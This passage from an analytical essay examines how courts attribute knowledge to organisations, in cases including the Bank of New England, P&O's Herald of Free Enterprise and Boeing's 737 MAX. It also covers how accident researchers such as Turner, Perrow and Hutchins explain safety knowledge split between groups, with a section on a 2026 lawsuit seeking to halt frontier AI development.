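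The doctrine may have mattered less to the verdict than its fame suggests. Nyquist, Bronstein and Woldemichael (2026), who are corporate defence lawyers, argue in *How DOJ Is Rethinking Corporate Crime Prosecution Tactics* that the appeal court really relied on one head teller, who knew that the withdrawals were reportable and once let one pass because McDonough was "a good customer". Their reading is weakened by the jury's decision to acquit that teller of helping the bank to break the law. The jury may instead have convicted the bank for flagrant indifference, which the First Circuit thought the evidence also supported.

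### Why intentions do not add up

Nyquist and colleagues give an example in which employee A certifies to a government agency that the company has no conflict of interest. Employee B knows of a conflict but has never heard of the certificate. Between them they know enough to work out that the certificate is false, but neither has lied, because A believed the statement and B made none. One fact can follow from two others, but a decision to deceive doesn't follow from A's honest mistake and B's unrelated knowledge, because somebody has to make that decision.

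Science Applications International Corporation (SAIC) advised the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission on rules for recycling radioactive material, and promised that it had no conflicting interests. It was also working for firms involved in recycling such material from a government site in Tennessee. The trial judge told the jurors to treat the employees' knowledge as "one collective pool of information", and they found that SAIC had knowingly submitted 60 false claims for payment. With damages tripled and penalties added, the judgment was about $6.5 million.

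In *United States v. Science Applications International Corporation* (2010), the D.C. Circuit set aside the fraud verdict and ordered a new trial. The judges pointed out that the instruction let a jury hold SAIC liable even if nobody there knew about both the government contract and the other work, and even if the company had taken reasonable steps to look for conflicts. They also answered the First Circuit's worry about companies that use their internal divisions to avoid liability. The statute's definition of "knowingly" covers deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard, so a company that arranges not to learn the truth is already liable. This is a good reply, but it works only for offences with such a definition.

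Courts are at least as strict when investors accuse a company of fraud. In the Fifth Circuit's *Southland Securities Corporation v. INSpire Insurance Solutions Inc* (2004), the judges looked for an intent to deceive, or severe recklessness, in the officials who made or approved the company's statement or supplied information for it. What the rest of the staff knew was not enough. Proskauer's *Corporate Scienter Requires Link Between Employees with Knowledge and the Alleged Misstatements* describes a similar ruling in New York about makers of surgical gowns. ("Scienter" is the legal term for a guilty state of mind.)

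This approach leaves a loophole. A chief executive might know that the publicity department was about to issue a false statement in good faith, and keep quiet. In a 2008 case about the telecoms company Tellabs, another appeals court narrowed the loophole by starting from the statement. It imagined General Motors announcing that it had sold a million sport utility vehicles in a year when it had sold none. Someone who knew the claim was false must have approved it, so investors need not name that person when they file their claim. Ligansky (2024) defends this "speech approach" as the correct application of the securities statute, although the approach still presupposes a guilty individual.

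Prosecutors came closest to combining employees' intentions after a gas pipeline owned by Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) exploded in San Bruno, California, in 2010, killing eight people. They told a grand jury that the company could wilfully break safety rules through its employees' combined actions, and in 2015 a judge let the indictment stand. At the trial the following year, however, the judge told jurors that they could find PG&E wilful only if a particular employee had acted wilfully. The Justice Department's *PG&E Found Guilty* records that they still convicted the company of multiple safety violations. Prosecutors have since become more cautious. According to Nyquist and colleagues, the then head of the department's Criminal Division said in December 2025 that it did not want to hold companies liable for diffuse knowledge, though he allowed for exceptions.

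The GM ignition switch case fits this pattern. The government dated GM's concealment from spring 2012, when identifiable employees knew all the relevant facts. It could have used the collective knowledge doctrine to argue for a date about ten years earlier, when GM's staff apparently knew those facts collectively but no single employee knew them all.

### The Herald of Free Enterprise

English judges used to consider the knowledge of far fewer people when deciding what a company knew. On 6 March 1987 the car ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open. The sea flooded the car deck and the ship capsized, killing 193 people, according to *Flooding and capsize of ro-ro passenger ferry Herald of Free Enterprise*, the British government's page on the accident. The assistant bosun, whose job was to close the doors, was asleep in his cabin. The first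 officer was supposed to make sure they were closed, but went to his next post without doing so. The captain couldn't see the doors from the bridge, and assumed they were closed because nobody had told him otherwise.

Some managers ashore knew that the company's ships had sailed with open doors before, but hadn't warned the other captains. They had also turned down captains' requests for a light on the bridge to show whether the doors were shut. The Los Angeles Times' *Judge Blames ‘Sloppiness’ in Ferry Wreck* reported that the judge who led the official inquiry blamed three crew members and also accused the owners of negligence. An inquest jury returned verdicts of unlawful killing in 187 cases.

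Prosecutors charged the owners, by then called P&O European Ferries (Dover), and seven individuals with manslaughter. The company argued that only a natural person can commit manslaughter, according to an extract from the ruling, *P&O European Ferries (Dover) Ltd*. Mr Justice Turner disagreed. *Master or Servant*, an article on companies' liability for ships' captains, quotes him accepting that a company could be guilty through a person who was its "embodiment".

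Under the "directing mind" rule, only people at the top, such as directors and others they had given real control, counted as the company. The House of Lords applied this rule in 1971 to a case in which a Tesco supermarket had advertised cheap washing powder after running out of it. The store's manager should have noticed, but the Lords held that he did not count as the company, so Tesco escaped conviction.

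The case against P&O collapsed in October 1990. Turner refused to add one person's faults to another's, so the prosecution needed at least one senior person who was individually guilty of manslaughter. It had to show that the danger of sailing with open doors should have been obvious to that person, but experienced ferry officers had testified that it had never occurred to them. The judge directed the jury to acquit the company and the five most senior defendants. Godalming College's *History of corporate manslaughter* puts the failure down to the lack of any single "controlling mind" to whom the negligence could be attributed. The men responsible for the doors were too junior to count as the company in law, and its senior people were too removed from that work.

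The rule was much harder on small firms. A company was first convicted of manslaughter in England in 1994, after four teenagers died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay. The managing director ran the company closely enough for the jury to convict them both. The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, proposed a separate offence of corporate killing in *Involuntary Manslaughter* (1996). According to The Independent, the Commission considered the search for a controlling mind the main reason prosecutions failed.

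The problem became clearer after a rail crash at Southall killed seven people in 1997. The train company paid a £1.5 million fine for a safety offence, because of what the trial judge called "a serious fault of senior management". But the Court of Appeal's 2000 judgment, published by the legal database BAILII, confirmed that a jury could not convict the company of gross negligence manslaughter without finding an identified person guilty of it, even though the offence does not require proof of the defendant's state of mind. It seemed that a company could avoid a manslaughter conviction despite serious fault in its senior management, if no individual manager was guilty.

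The Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007, in force since April 2008, removed the need to find that person. An organisation commits the offence if the way it manages or organises its activities causes a death and amounts to a gross breach of its duty of care to the victim. A breach is gross if the organisation's conduct falls far below what could reasonably be expected. The way senior management ran or organised the activities must be a substantial element in the breach, but no individual needs to have known the whole danger. Jurors must consider how seriously the organisation broke safety law, and may consider whether its attitudes and accepted practices encouraged the failure. Under the Act, jurors in the *Herald* case could have weighed the missing light, the earlier sailings and the crew's overlapping duties together.

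The first company convicted under the Act, in 2011, was a small engineering firm with a single director, so the case is weak evidence of how well the Act works against a company the size of P&O.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one off Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. On both flights, a program called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) reacted to a faulty sensor by repeatedly pushing the nose down. Boeing had meant MCAS to act only in rare situations when the nose was pitched steeply up. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes how Boeing then gave the program more authority and let it rely on a single sensor.

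In early 2016, Boeing made crucial changes to MCAS, extending it from sharp turns at high speed to low-speed flight and increasing how far it could move the horizontal stabiliser on the tail at one time from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. Some people knew far more about the program than others.

| Who | What they knew before the first crash |
|---|---|
| Engineers and test pilots who worked on the redesign | MCAS now acted at low speed and with more force |
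| Chief project engineer, who approved the aircraft's design | By his own account, not that MCAS used one sensor or could act repeatedly |
| Some certification staff at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | MCAS now acted at low speed, because Boeing employees had told them |
| The FAA group that set pilot training | Only the original, high-speed version |
| Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the aircraft | The low-speed version from November 2016, according to prosecutors |
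| Most airline pilots | Nothing, because their manuals did not explain MCAS |

Forkner was Boeing's main contact with the FAA's training group. Boeing wanted the group to let existing 737 pilots switch to the MAX without simulator sessions, which are expensive for airlines. In March 2016 Forkner asked the group to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, saying the program worked only far outside normal flight. That November, after a simulator session, he told a colleague that MCAS was acting at low speed and that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". He did not correct what he had told the group, and its July 2017 report left MCAS out.

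In January 2021 the US government charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the United States, but agreed to drop the charge after three years if Boeing met the terms of a deferred prosecution agreement. Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, most of it in compensation to airlines. It admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's training group about MCAS, but did not admit to any crime in the design of the program. The agreement described the misconduct as neither pervasive nor facilitated by senior management, and noted that other Boeing employees had told other FAA staff about MCAS's wider range.

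This last detail creates a problem for treating employees' combined knowledge as their organisation's. Under the collective knowledge doctrine, Boeing knew what MCAS had become because its engineers did. By the same reasoning, the FAA also knew, which makes it hard to argue that Boeing deceived the agency. The agreement avoided this problem by specifying that two pilots had deceived one group of FAA officials.

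Prosecutors then tried Forkner in Texas on charges of scheming to defraud airlines by misleading the FAA. His lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had never told him about the expansion, that his message described a malfunctioning simulator, and that he was a scapegoat. In March 2022 the jury took less than two hours to acquit him of all four remaining counts. The jury gave no reasons, but the charges depended on his having understood the change and schemed to hide it. Because knowledge of the change was divided within Boeing, the defence could plausibly question whether he had understood it.

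Boeing had therefore admitted to a fraud committed through a man whom a jury acquitted. The two outcomes are formally compatible because the charges differed, the admission also covered a second pilot who was never prosecuted, and Boeing negotiated its admission without testing the evidence at trial. But the result is still awkward for a rule that derives a company's guilty mind from its employees. The Bank of New England's case ended similarly, with the bank convicted and its tellers found not guilty.

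The case against Boeing never reached a verdict. In May 2024 the Justice Department told the court that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to run a proper programme to prevent and detect fraud. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but in December the judge rejected the deal, partly because of its terms for choosing an independent monitor. The two sides replaced it with a non-prosecution agreement worth about $1.1 billion. In November 2025 the judge dismissed the charge at the department's request, though he wrote that he disagreed that this served the public interest.

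Different engineers at Boeing knew about different risks. In a simulator session in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and judged the result catastrophic. The chief project engineer told congressional investigators that he hadn't known of this when he approved the design. Barkett and colleagues therefore oversimplify when they say that Boeing's engineers "knew the risks" and that commercial pressure overrode them. American criminal law gave prosecutors no easy way to charge Boeing with failing to combine what its engineers knew. A jury applying the 2007 Act could have considered that failure directly.

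### Suing AI developers over their leaders' warnings

AI developers are in the opposite situation, because some of their leaders have said publicly that the technology could destroy civilisation. On 12 November 2026 the consumer group Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in a California state court, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. The nonprofits want a court order stopping each company from developing or deploying anything more capable than its best current model. They are suing under the state's unfair competition law, and argue that the companies are endangering public health and interfering with other people's computer systems.

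Athrappully (2026), in *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone*, reports that the complaint alleges the companies themselves put "terrifying and intolerably high odds" on disaster. The complaint moves rather quickly from the leaders' views to the companies' views. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives a one-in-four chance of things going very badly, but that is one person's estimate. The complaint also quotes a warning that Elon Musk gave in 2023, before SpaceX had an AI division. A better example of an official position is the securities filing, cited in the complaint, in which Anthropic said that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

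The difference may not decide the case, since California's unfair competition law does not generally require proof of a guilty state of mind. The plaintiffs can use the warnings simply as evidence that the danger is real. The companies could answer that a forecast about the industry's future does not make their present conduct unlawful. Treating such warnings as admissions would also give executives a good reason to stop making them.

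As of mid-November 2026, the suit had been filed but no ruling had been reported. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* adds that a Florida court had yet to decide a related request, made in September by the state's attorney general, to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight.

### Legal rules and theories of group belief

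None of the philosophers' theories quite matches the collective knowledge doctrine. Bird's account of social knowing comes close, but it requires a working way to find and use the information, which the doctrine does not. *Respondeat superior* is broad in a different way, since a court may attribute to a company what only one of its hundred thousand employees knows. Both doctrines are easier to defend as rules about who should pay for harm than as descriptions of what a company believes.

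The directing mind rule resembles Tuomela's account of operative members, with the courts deciding in advance that only a few people at the top qualify. Unlike his account, it requires one of them to be personally guilty. The judges in *Southland* also looked for operative members, but identified them by their part in a particular statement. They insisted on knowing what those people really thought, which is closer to Lackey's account. Under both approaches, a board that lies cannot defend itself by claiming that the company believed the statement.

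The AI suit treats public statements by people in authority as the company's view, much as Gilbert's joint commitment account would if members had authorised those people to speak for them. Private estimates by executives would not count.

List and Pettit's idea of a group as an agent in its own right fits two of the rules, flagrant organisational indifference and the 2007 Act, because under both an organisation can be at fault through its procedures when no member is individually guilty. The Act goes further than their theory because the offence does not require the organisation to hold any belief. A jury could convict a ferry company under the Act without deciding whether the company believed the doors were shut.

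## How does accident research describe safety knowledge that is split between groups?

Accident researchers read inquiry reports to find out why people who together knew enough to prevent a disaster failed to do so. *Anatomy of a Disaster* (2010), by the sociologist John Downer, recounts that until the late 1970s the causes of technological disasters were studied almost exclusively by engineers. The British sociologist Barry Turner changed that by asking what the people involved had known beforehand and how they had interpreted it.

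### Turner and the incubation period

Turner's *The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters* (1976) compares the public inquiries into three British disasters. At Aberfan in South Wales in 1966, a tip of colliery waste slid down a mountain onto a village school and killed 144 people, 116 of them children. At Hixon in Staffordshire in 1968, an express train hit a road transporter carrying a 120-ton transformer over an automatic level crossing, killing 11 people. In 1973, a fire at Summerland, a leisure centre on the Isle of Man, killed 50 people.

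In each case, several organisations each had part of the information. The barriers at Hixon came down only 24 seconds before a train arrived, while the transporter needed about a minute to clear the track. Railway engineers knew how the barriers worked and the haulage firm knew how slowly its transporter moved, but nobody at the crossing put the two facts together. Neither the crew nor their police escort telephoned the signalman before crossing, as a sign required drivers of very slow vehicles to do. At Summerland, one firm of architects was responsible for the building's shell and another for the interior. They left a gap between a steel wall with a combustible coating and a combustible inner lining, and the fire spread there before people inside realised how serious it was.

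The National Coal Board, which ran the Aberfan tips, had plenty of warning. According to the University of Oxford, it had put one tip on springs shown on the Ordnance Survey map. The British Academy's *Lessons from the Aberfan disaster and its aftermath* adds that the tips had slid in 1944 and 1963, and that the Board had no policy on tipping. The area's civil engineer and mechanical engineer were feuding. When the local council complained about the danger from coal slurry behind the school, neither inspected the tip, though the mechanical engineer claimed to have. The slurry was also what Turner calls a decoy, a visible problem that draws attention away from a worse one, here the tip's instability.

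Turner describes the development of a disaster in six stages.

| Stage | What happens | At Aberfan |
|---|---|---|
| Normal starting point | People share beliefs about hazards and take matching precautions | Mining officials worry about pits, not tips |
| Incubation period | Events that contradict those beliefs accumulate, and people miss or misread them | Two earlier slides and the council's complaint |
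| Precipitating event | Something happens that people cannot overlook | The tip gives way |
| Onset | The harm follows | Waste buries the school and nearby houses |
| Rescue and salvage | People improvise and begin to revise their beliefs | Miners and villagers dig for survivors |
| Full cultural readjustment | An inquiry reports, and beliefs and precautions change | A tribunal blames the Board in 1967, and a law on tips follows in 1969 |

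The last stage is the least reliable. Elliott found in *Organisational Learning From Crisis* that British football changed its practices very little after fatal disasters at its grounds in 1946, 1971 and 1985.

Turner's incubation period covers only events that people miss or misread. He counts a bad response to a recognised warning as a different kind of failure, in a passage from his later book quoted in the retrospective *Barry Turner*. At GM, incubation in this sense ended in spring 2012, so it cannot explain the delay that followed.

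According to *Organizational disasters* (Choo, 2008), *Man-Made Disasters* (1978) draws on 84 official accident reports published over eleven years. Its most useful idea for scattered safety knowledge is the "variable disjunction of information", in which several parties dealing with one problem cannot all obtain exactly the same information, so they interpret the problem differently. The gaps between them are "variable" because they shift as people learn and talk to one another. The parties could close any one gap with enough time and money, but both are limited, and the parties often can't tell which gap matters.

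Distributed knowledge is what would follow if people combined their facts. Turner was more interested in what people conclude from the facts they already have. People with only part of the information rarely notice that the rest is missing. At Hixon the crew had a police escort and an approved route, which presumably seemed like all they needed to know, so they had no reason to look for a railwayman's figure of 24 seconds.

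Some failures of this kind have causes other than a failure to combine facts. Ansell's *Disaster Incubation* repeats the sociologist Andrew Hopkins's summary of the ways Turner thought information goes to waste. Nobody may have the information, or people may have it but not appreciate it, fail to assemble it, keep bad news from senior managers, or have no category in which to put it. Diane Vaughan later used the term structural secrecy for the way division of labour and hierarchy hide information without anyone intending it.

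Turner was also suspicious of agreement. Turner wrote that organisations achieve a minimum of coordination by persuading their decision-makers to neglect the same kinds of consideration. At Aberfan, the shared belief that tips were harmless let officials dismiss complaints from people outside the industry. Turner also recognised that powerful organisations can decide which hazards count officially. A villager had different information from the National Coal Board, and was also much less likely to get their interpretation accepted.

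### Perrow and systems nobody can comprehend

Turner assumed that warnings existed and asked why people missed them. The American sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some accidents give no recognisable warning. His main example was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. In Downer's account, moisture leaking from a blocked water filter tripped valves and cut off cooling water. The valves on the backup supply were closed, and a tag hanging from a switch hid the light that would have shown this. A relief valve then stuck open, but its indicator led the operators to think it had shut. Each of these faults was ordinary, and none would have been dangerous alone.

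Perrow thought such accidents inevitable, or "normal", in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts affect one another in unfamiliar ways that operators cannot see. In a tightly coupled system, the effects spread too fast for anyone to intervene. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because trouble in the sociology department is unlikely to spread to physics. An assembly line is tightly coupled but simple. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled.

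The staff at Three Mile Island and the plant's designers might have had distributed knowledge of the danger, as logicians define the term, because the accident followed from facts about valves, pipes and lights that one or another of them knew. But in practice nobody could have picked out this combination of facts in advance from billions of others, and the operators had only minutes to work it out once the accident began.

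Perrow also saw a problem in deciding who should be in charge. Complex systems need authority to rest with the people closest to the trouble, since only they can investigate it, but tightly coupled systems leave no time to investigate and so need central control and drilled responses. Perrow didn't think an organisation could do both properly, and concluded that society should give up a few technologies, including nuclear power.

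Three Mile Island is not a fully convincing example of a system accident. In September 1977 the same type of valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant that also had a Babcock & Wilcox reactor, and operators there had also cut the emergency cooling too early. The reactor was running at low power and was not harmed. Thirteen months before the meltdown at Three Mile Island, a Babcock & Wilcox engineer warned colleagues in writing that at full power the fuel might well have been damaged, but the company did not pass the warning on to other plants before the meltdown. The exact sequence of faults may have been unforeseeable, but the engineer had foreseen its most dangerous part, so Barkett and colleagues have good reason to treat the accident as a case of structural secrecy as well as complexity. Perrow himself thought that only a few disasters were system accidents and that most had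 organisational causes.

### Hutchins on the bridge of a ship

Work that no individual fully understands can also go well. For *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), Edwin Hutchins, who studies how people think at work, watched sailors navigate a US Navy helicopter carrier in and out of harbour. On each side of the ship, a sailor sights a landmark through a telescopic instrument and reads its bearing. The sailors report the bearings by telephone to a recorder, who logs them. A plotter draws each bearing as a line on the chart, and the ship is where the lines cross. The team repeats this every few minutes. The sailors taking bearings don't know where the ship is, and the plotter can't see the landmarks.

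Hutchins concluded that the people, log, telephone and chart together do the thinking. Much of this depends on the chart, because anyone who draws three lines on it correctly has combined three people's observations without having to reason about them. This arrangement is an example of what Bird requires for a group to know something.

On one trip the ship's gyrocompass failed, and the team had to correct every bearing by hand for the difference between magnetic and true north. After dozens of bearings, they settled into an efficient way of sharing the arithmetic. Nobody had designed this method, and the team was using it before any of them could have described it. So a group can learn a procedure that its members have not consciously learned.

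Hutchins's computer simulations suggest that more communication is not always better. Each member of a simulated group had to choose between two interpretations of the same evidence. When members influenced one another strongly from the start, they quickly settled on one interpretation and kept it even when the evidence favoured the other. Both interpretations persisted in the group for longer when members worked alone first and communicated later. *TEAM-SimHRA* (2026) uses the term "collective frame lock" for a similar pattern in nuclear accidents, where a team's commitment to its first diagnosis prevents it from considering contrary information.

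### The same picture, or pictures that fit together?

Psychologists and engineers who study pilots, soldiers and plant operators speak of "situation awareness". Mica Endsley's standard definition has three levels: perceiving what is around you, understanding what it means, and projecting what will happen next. In 2006 Neville Stanton, Paul Salmon and colleagues proposed that in large systems this awareness is distributed. For example, a pilot and an air traffic controller attend to the same aircraft, but the pilot needs to know its fuel and engine state, while the controller needs to know its distance from other aircraft. Giving each of them all the other's information would mostly add clutter. Their understandings of the situation have to be compatible, and the right information has to pass between them at the right moment.

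Endsley objected in 2015 that only people are aware of anything, and argued that the data in a display or database are useless until somebody who has to act perceives and understands them. Endsley also denied having claimed that team members need an identical understanding of the situation, saying they need to share only what their jobs have in common. Stanton, Salmon and colleagues replied that they were describing a whole system, in which awareness arises from the interactions between people and equipment, so studying people individually would miss it.

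A good test of both views is the accident of 14 April 1994, when two US Air Force fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing 26 people. Controllers in a radar aircraft had tracked the helicopters on and off and had spoken to their pilots. The fighter pilots believed that no friendly aircraft had yet entered the zone and mistook the Black Hawks for Iraqi helicopters. The controllers did not correct them. Stanton and Salmon would call this a failed exchange within a system that had the necessary information. Endsley would say that the pilots lacked awareness, regardless of what was on a screen elsewhere. On either view, the fighter pilots needed the controllers to tell them that the helicopters were friendly, but did not need the rest of what the controllers knew.

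Scott Snook, a former army officer, explained in *Friendly Fire* (2000) how the groups had come to hold incompatible beliefs. Written orders said that fighters had to search the zone before anyone else entered. Over nearly three years, the helicopter crews had got used to going in first, because their work required it and nothing bad happened. They also stayed on the radio frequency meant for aircraft outside the zone. Snook calls this gradual departure of local habits from written rules "practical drift". It is harmless as long as the groups rarely depend on one another. When they suddenly do, each group assumes that the others still follow the rules. The people involved had mutual knowledge of most of the rules, but they also shared a false belief that everyone else was obeying them.

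Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, analysed the same shootdown as a problem of control. In Leveson's theory, anyone or anything that controls a hazardous process (a pilot, a manager, a regulator, a piece of software) relies on a "process model", a representation of the process's current state and how it will respond. Accidents often happen because this model no longer matches the process, usually for lack of feedback, and the controller does something that would have been safe if the model had been right. Two controllers of the same process can also have conflicting models. Leveson and Dulac (2009) contrast this engineering approach with Perrow's theory and with research on high-reliability organisations. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* describes a radiotherapy incident in which other treatment centres in the same enterprise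 had already had similar incidents, but staff had not widely discussed them.

None of these researchers thinks that everyone must know everything, but they differ over how much people need to have in common. Stanton and Salmon require the least, while Leveson requires consistent models wherever two controllers act on the same thing. Compatible beliefs are a more realistic aim for a large organisation than identical ones, but people whose beliefs conflict usually cannot tell, because each knows only their own. The fighter pilots and the helicopter crews, for example, were equally confident. Someone, or a device like Hutchins's chart, has to compare the two sets of beliefs, and whoever compares them needs to understand much of both.

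### The cement tests for the Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010, gas and oil burst from the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico and set fire to the drilling rig *Deepwater Horizon*. Eleven people died. Three companies had divided the work. BP was in charge of the well, Transocean owned the rig and employed most of its crew, and Halliburton designed and pumped the cement that was supposed to seal the bottom of the well. A presidential commission, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, investigated the accident and published its report, *Deep Water*, in January 2011.

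Halliburton had mixed nitrogen bubbles into the cement to make it lighter, because heavy cement might have fractured the rock. The foam has to be stable, because if the bubbles merge or escape before the cement sets, the cement may not seal the well. The Commission found records of four laboratory tests of the foam's stability.

| Halliburton's test | Result | What reached BP |
|---|---|---|
| February, earlier test | Unstable, the worse of the two February results | Apparently nothing |
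| February, later test | Unstable | The data, in a report attached to an email of 8 March |
| About 13 April, with better information about the well | Unstable | Apparently nothing |
| From about 2 a.m. on 18 April, after preparing the cement for longer | Arguably stable | The result, on 26 April, six days after the blowout |

The last test would normally have taken 48 hours, and Halliburton finished pumping the cement shortly before that time was up. It may have pumped the cement without a successful test result. Halliburton argued that the February tests were preliminary and that its laboratory had carried out the first April test incorrectly. Even if both points are true, they are reasons to get a successful result before pumping. Chevron's laboratory tested similar materials for the Commission that autumn and could not produce a stable foam.

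The email of 8 March gave BP one of the failed results six weeks before the blowout, but the Commission found no sign that anyone there questioned it. Halliburton didn't draw attention to the figures either. Halliburton's engineer for the well had a desk in BP's Houston office, so distance did not stop the two companies from discussing the tests. BP's engineers had complained about the quality of this engineer's work, yet they did not check that the tests were complete. In Turner's terms, BP had the information but failed to appreciate it, so forwarding it again would not have solved the problem.

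BP's engineers on shore based their confidence on a different measurement. While Halliburton pumped the cement, about as much drilling mud came back up the well as went down. This suggested that the cement was not leaking into the rock, but it did not show whether the foam was stable. Because of this result, the engineers sent home a team from another contractor, Schlumberger, that was standing by on the morning of 20 April to test the cement in place. In Leveson's terms, they updated their process model with feedback about the wrong variable.

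That evening the crew lowered the pressure in the well to see whether fluid would flow into it. The gauge on the drill pipe rose to 1,400 pounds per square inch when it should have stayed at zero. Members of the Transocean crew attributed this to a "bladder effect", an explanation that experts later rejected. BP's supervisors on the rig eventually accepted the test because a second pipe showed no flow. As far as the record shows, none of them knew that the cement had failed laboratory tests. The reading was alarming on its own, but someone who knew about the failed tests would have had a ready explanation for it.

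Transocean also had relevant knowledge from an earlier incident. In December 2009, gas entered a well on another of its rigs, in the North Sea, after the crew had passed a similar pressure test and relaxed. Transocean prepared a presentation about the incident and, on 14 April 2010, sent a warning to some of its rigs, but neither reached the *Deepwater Horizon*. The company said that the circumstances were different, but the Commission called the differences largely cosmetic.

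The files of BP, Halliburton and Transocean contained three failed tests, an arguable success and a near miss elsewhere. Together these were evidence of danger, but they did not prove that the well would blow out, so the companies did not have distributed knowledge that it would. Pooling the evidence would have given everyone a good reason to stop and check, and that would probably have been enough to prevent the blowout.

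### Does hindsight create the connections?

The table of cement tests is easy to read because it leaves out everything else that BP's engineers were dealing with that spring. Investigators also know how events turned out, which can make the outcome seem more likely than it did beforehand. In an experiment published by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff in 1975, people read about a war between the British and the Gurkhas in 1814. Those who didn't know how it ended gave a British victory an average probability of about 34 per cent. Others, who were told that the British had won and asked to judge how likely this had been, put it at about 57 per cent.

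They also choose their cases by outcome. Perrow complained that accident investigations look only at systems that failed, and never at systems with the same characteristics that did not fail. This objection applies to some sweeping claims. *Mastering Uncertainty* (2025) reports on a study of more than 500 disasters and identifies the concealment of information about risk as a common root cause. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, argue that people usually knew about the hazards beforehand and did not act on them. Both may be right, but a collection of disasters, however large, cannot show how often organisations conceal or ignore equally worrying information without a disaster following.

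Suppose, for illustration, that one well in 1,000 will blow out because of bad cement, and that a stability test fails before 90 per cent of those blowouts but also before 10 per cent of safe jobs. After a blowout, investigators will usually find a failed test and wonder how anyone could have ignored it. But a failed test raises the chance of a blowout only from 0.1 per cent to about 0.9 per cent, so an engineer who saw one and still expected the well to be fine would be right more than 99 times out of 100.

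But being probably right is not a good reason to carry on. BP has put the cost of the disaster at more than $60 billion, and drilling at Macondo cost about $1 million a day. Even if only one well in 100,000 would blow out in this way, the expected loss after a failed test is more than $5 million, enough to justify waiting a few days for a better result. Engineers run stability tests to find out whether the cement will hold, so the investigators did not invent the connection between the test and the danger. Hindsight is a much stronger objection when a fact became relevant only through a coincidence, as with the tag that hid a light at Three Mile Island, than when somebody had gathered it to answer the question that mattered.

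According to *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021), supporters of Perrow's theory had dismissed incubation as useful only after an accident, and Snook developed practical drift with this criticism in mind. An organisation can look for drift before anything goes wrong by comparing what people do with what the rules require. It will find a lot of drift, most of it harmless, so the comparison is more useful if it focuses on rules that another group relies on.

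### Knowledge that nobody had

Downer makes a more radical objection, that some disasters come from beliefs that were reasonable and widely shared but false. He calls these "epistemic accidents" and gives the example of Aloha Airlines Flight 243, a Boeing 737 that lost an eighteen-foot section of its roof over Hawaii on 28 April 1988. A flight attendant was swept out and died, but the pilots managed to land.

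Boeing had divided the aircraft's skin into panels about ten inches square, with reinforcing straps between them, so that a tear would open a small flap and let the air out gently. The design allowed for cracks up to 40 inches long. Engineers knew metal fatigue produces tiny cracks around rivet holes, but believed these grew slowly enough for inspectors to find them long before they reached that length. On Flight 243, many tiny cracks along one row of rivets joined almost at once and ran past the straps.

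Boeing had tested its beliefs fairly carefully. It drove two 15-inch blades into a pressurised section of fuselage, and the skin tore safely. It also pressurised and depressurised half a fuselage 150,000 times, twice the number expected in an aircraft's life, and found no major cracks. But the test fuselage was new, properly bonded and dry, while the Aloha aircraft was nineteen years old, had poorly bonded joints and had spent those years in warm, salty air. The engineers could not have known that these differences mattered without the theory that later came out of the accident.

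Boeing, the airline and the regulator could not have worked out that theory by meeting if none of them had the facts from which it follows. In terms of distributed knowledge, their combined information was consistent with the roof holding. Pooling it might even have done harm, since each party would have found that the others also expected the roof to hold. Downer expects epistemic accidents to be most common in highly innovative technology, where engineers have little experience with which to correct their theories. Unlike Perrow's normal accidents, they are likely to happen again until somebody finds the cause, and finding it teaches engineers something new.

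The category is convincing, but Flight 243 doesn't fit it perfectly. Although nobody knew that small cracks could join up so suddenly, several people had information that could have kept this aircraft on the ground. Boeing had known for years that the joints on early 737s could separate and corrode. In 1987 it advised airlines to inspect all the joints of this type for cracks, but the FAA's order that year made inspection compulsory for only some of them. One passenger noticed a crack in the fuselage while boarding and did not mention it to the crew. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigated, blamed Aloha's maintenance programme, though Downer points out that the airline suffered few if any sanctions.

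## Did NASA hold one belief about the risk of the space shuttle?

NASA lost two space shuttles, each with a crew of seven. *Challenger* broke up just over a minute after launch on 28 January 1986, and *Columbia* broke up on its way home on 1 February 2003. Engineers had worried beforehand about the damage that led to each loss, so neither was an epistemic accident of the kind Downer describes. It is harder to say how dangerous NASA as a whole believed the shuttle was.

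### Estimates a thousand times apart

The Rogers Commission, appointed by the president, investigated the loss of *Challenger*. In an appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, the physicist Richard Feynman found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 per flight. Working engineers gave the higher estimates, and management gave the very low ones. At 1 in 100,000, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

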